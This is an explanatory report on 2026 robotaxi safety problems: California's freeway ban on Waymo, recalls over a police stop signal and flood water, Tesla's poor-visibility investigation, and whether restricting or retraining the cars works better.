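The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from all state freeways on 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the incidents in May.

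Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the order changed the company's permit. Waymo's ordinary service continues on other streets. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 allow such targeted restrictions, so the department can respond to a specific weakness without taking a company's whole fleet off the road. A regulator that can only suspend a permit completely may hesitate to act when nobody has been hurt.

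To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The state now has to agree that the repair is good enough for freeways, a decision the company made on its own in June. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which the ban on driverless testing does not prevent.

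Waymo also stopped freeway rides outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* calls this the second freeway pause of the year, after one in May. Waymo's June filing also records restrictions in April, so this was at least the third time the company had limited freeway driving.

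All 4,488 cars had the interim restrictions by 11 November, according to Tiền Phong. When Waymo announced the recalls on 20 November, it was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes.

### An officer hidden by traffic

The other November recall concerns a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Tiền Phong give the sequence from Waymo's filing:

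1. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it stopped.
2. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors.
3. The intersection ahead appeared clear, and the car moved forward although nobody had told it to go.
4. It hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The perception system recognised the officer's gesture correctly, but the software then did not keep the command in force while the officer was out of view. Spatial memorization helps some production cars avoid a similar mistake with signs.

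A police command is harder to store than a sign because it has no fixed end point. If the software drops it too soon, the car moves into crossing traffic. If the officer leaves while hidden from the car's view and the software never drops the command, the car could block the intersection indefinitely. A safer design would keep the command until the car detects a new one or has good evidence that the officer has gone, and would ask a remote assistant for help if the wait became unusually long.

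According to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Waymo finished the update on 6 November. The first cars received it in mid-September, about four months after the crash. Waymo says the crash is the only collision it has linked to the fault. That is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because intersections under police control are rare and a car can ignore an officer without hitting anything.

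### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into flood water, which washed it off the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, Waymo writes that the San Antonio car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". According to the report, a car with the defect might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop.

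The filing does not give the car's speed. Some accounts say the car entered the water at about 40 miles per hour, but that figure was the road's speed limit.

This was mainly a decision failure, since the car had detected the water and that it might be impassable. Slowing is reasonable in a puddle, where the danger is skidding or spray, but deep, moving water can carry away even a slow car. If the software can't distinguish a puddle from a flood, stopping is safer than slowing.

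A better estimate of the water's depth would have made the decision easier. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface of muddy water, not the road beneath it. A stored map of road heights could help in principle, because subtracting the road's height from the water's gives the depth. That would not work if the flood had washed away part of the road.

Waymo placed interim limits on every affected car the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars from driving where and when flooding was more likely on fast roads. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing it.

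The limits did not prevent further incidents. After a rainstorm in May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo then suspended all service in Dallas and five other cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to a 22 May update to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The newspaper adds that Waymo had previously believed it could fix the software without interrupting service.

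The April limits applied to faster roads, so a slower street could flood without triggering them. The water may also have risen before the weather controls took effect. In either case, the cars would again have had to rely on their own response to the water. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that, by October, Waymo said it had fixed the problems. Only heavy rain on many different streets would properly test that claim.

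### Glare, fog and dim lights

Flood water and cones can be clearly visible, but in glare, fog or dust the sensors may not record the hazard at all. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation followed four crashes involving the system in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

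An object detector gives no warning when it misses an object. If glare whitens half the image, the detector may output no boxes there, just as it would for an empty road. The system therefore needs a separate check for poor image quality, such as a measure of contrast or a comparison with another sensor. Lane lines that suddenly disappear could also be a warning.

The check has to work before a hazard appears. At 60 miles per hour, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 51 metres to stop, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react adds another 40. If fog limits the view to 50 metres, a driver warned only when an obstacle comes into view will hit it. The car therefore has to slow down or hand over to the driver when the view is too short, even if it has detected no obstacle.

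A driver supervising a Tesla may notice the fog even if the software does not detect it, but may also be as inattentive as the operator in Tempe was. A driverless car has no driver to intervene. It can use lidar and radar alongside its cameras, though dense fog or dust also weakens lidar.

Traffic lights can be hard to read too. The Dallas Observer describes a video that appears to show a Waymo car running a red light in Dallas, and quotes the company as saying the light "was heavily dimmed". If so, the perception system probably failed to recognise the red signal. With a stored map showing a traffic light at that junction, the car could have treated the missing signal as a reason to slow down.

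### Restricting the cars or retraining them

Restrictions are much faster to introduce than repairs. Waymo introduced its flood limits within a day, while its June freeway update took more than five weeks from the pause to the first return, and its update for police commands reached the last car six months after the crash. During those six months, the cars kept driving through intersections where the same kind of crash could happen. A restriction also protects people even when no one knows the exact cause.

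The reliability of a driving restriction depends on how it identifies the places to avoid. Freeways are permanent and appear on every map, so a ban on them is easy to enforce. The narrower limits of 6 November were meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but cars entered closed lanes three days later. The flood limits were also narrow, since they depended on the weather and the type of road. A narrow restriction works only if someone predicts the flood or learns about the closure, and rare events are hard to predict for much the same reasons they are hard to recognise.

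A narrow restriction works best for planned roadworks, which road authorities usually know about in advance, and worst for police traffic breaks, which can begin anywhere within minutes.

A broad ban is safer in this respect but cancels many more trips. Suppose one freeway trip in 1,000 meets a closed lane and a car enters one in 20 of those lanes. A complete ban then cancels 20,000 freeway trips for every entry it prevents. Those figures are made up, but the real number is probably also high. Some of the cancelled trips will move to ordinary streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions, so the ban shifts some of the risk from road workers to other people. It can still be the right choice while nobody knows how often the cars fail, because a car at freeway speed could kill several workers at once.

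GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that San Francisco similarly uses geofences (virtual boundaries) to keep robotaxis away from large events. The mayor's office reportedly considers robotaxis good in ordinary conditions but unreliable in unusual ones.

The same article shows why remote assistance can't replace either approach. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat each dead light as an all-way stop, but many stood still, and there were too few remote assistants to help them all. The cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. People had to remove about 60 of the cars from the roads.

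Remote assistance works when cars need help at different times. A blackout or storm can leave hundreds needing help at once, and a large freeway closure could too. Stopping may then keep each car's passengers safe but delay an ambulance, endangering the person waiting for it.

The cars still need retraining before they can use these roads safely, but a ban makes that harder because they no longer encounter closures on everyday trips. Tests with specialists behind the wheel can supply some of the missing experience. As with the school buses, about 300 independent encounters without an error would rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent. For freeways, these should be 300 different closures, including some at night and some with police vehicles, because repeated drives past the same cones would show only how the cars handle that closure.

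A restriction is therefore best used to allow time for a repair and a proper test of it. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, then changed its system and returned, but both times its cars had trouble with closed lanes again. Under California's order, Waymo can return only with evidence that the department accepts, so the strength of this safeguard will depend on what evidence the department requires.

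| Situation | What failed | Remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures, Phoenix, April 2026 | Recognition | Temporary freeway limits and better information about closures | Closed lanes in the Bay Area a month later, marked by cones |
| Coned lanes, Bay Area, May 2026 | Recognition, priorities or both | Freeway pause and the June software update | Yes, from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Recognition, and failure to avoid the lane | Limits on 6 November, then a full freeway pause | Yes, after the first limits; permanent remedy still in development on 20 November |
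| Police traffic break, 6 November 2026 | Not established | Full freeway pause | No test of a repair yet |
| Officer's stop signal, May 2026 | Decision: the software did not keep the command in force | Software update, completed on 6 November | No other collision that Waymo has linked to it |
| Flooded road, San Antonio, April 2026 | Decision: the car slowed but did not stop | Weather and map limits, then suspended service | Cars stopped in flood water in Atlanta in May; Waymo reported a fix by October |
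| Glare, fog and dust, Tesla driver assistance | Under investigation: whether the system detects poor visibility and responds | Not established | Not established |
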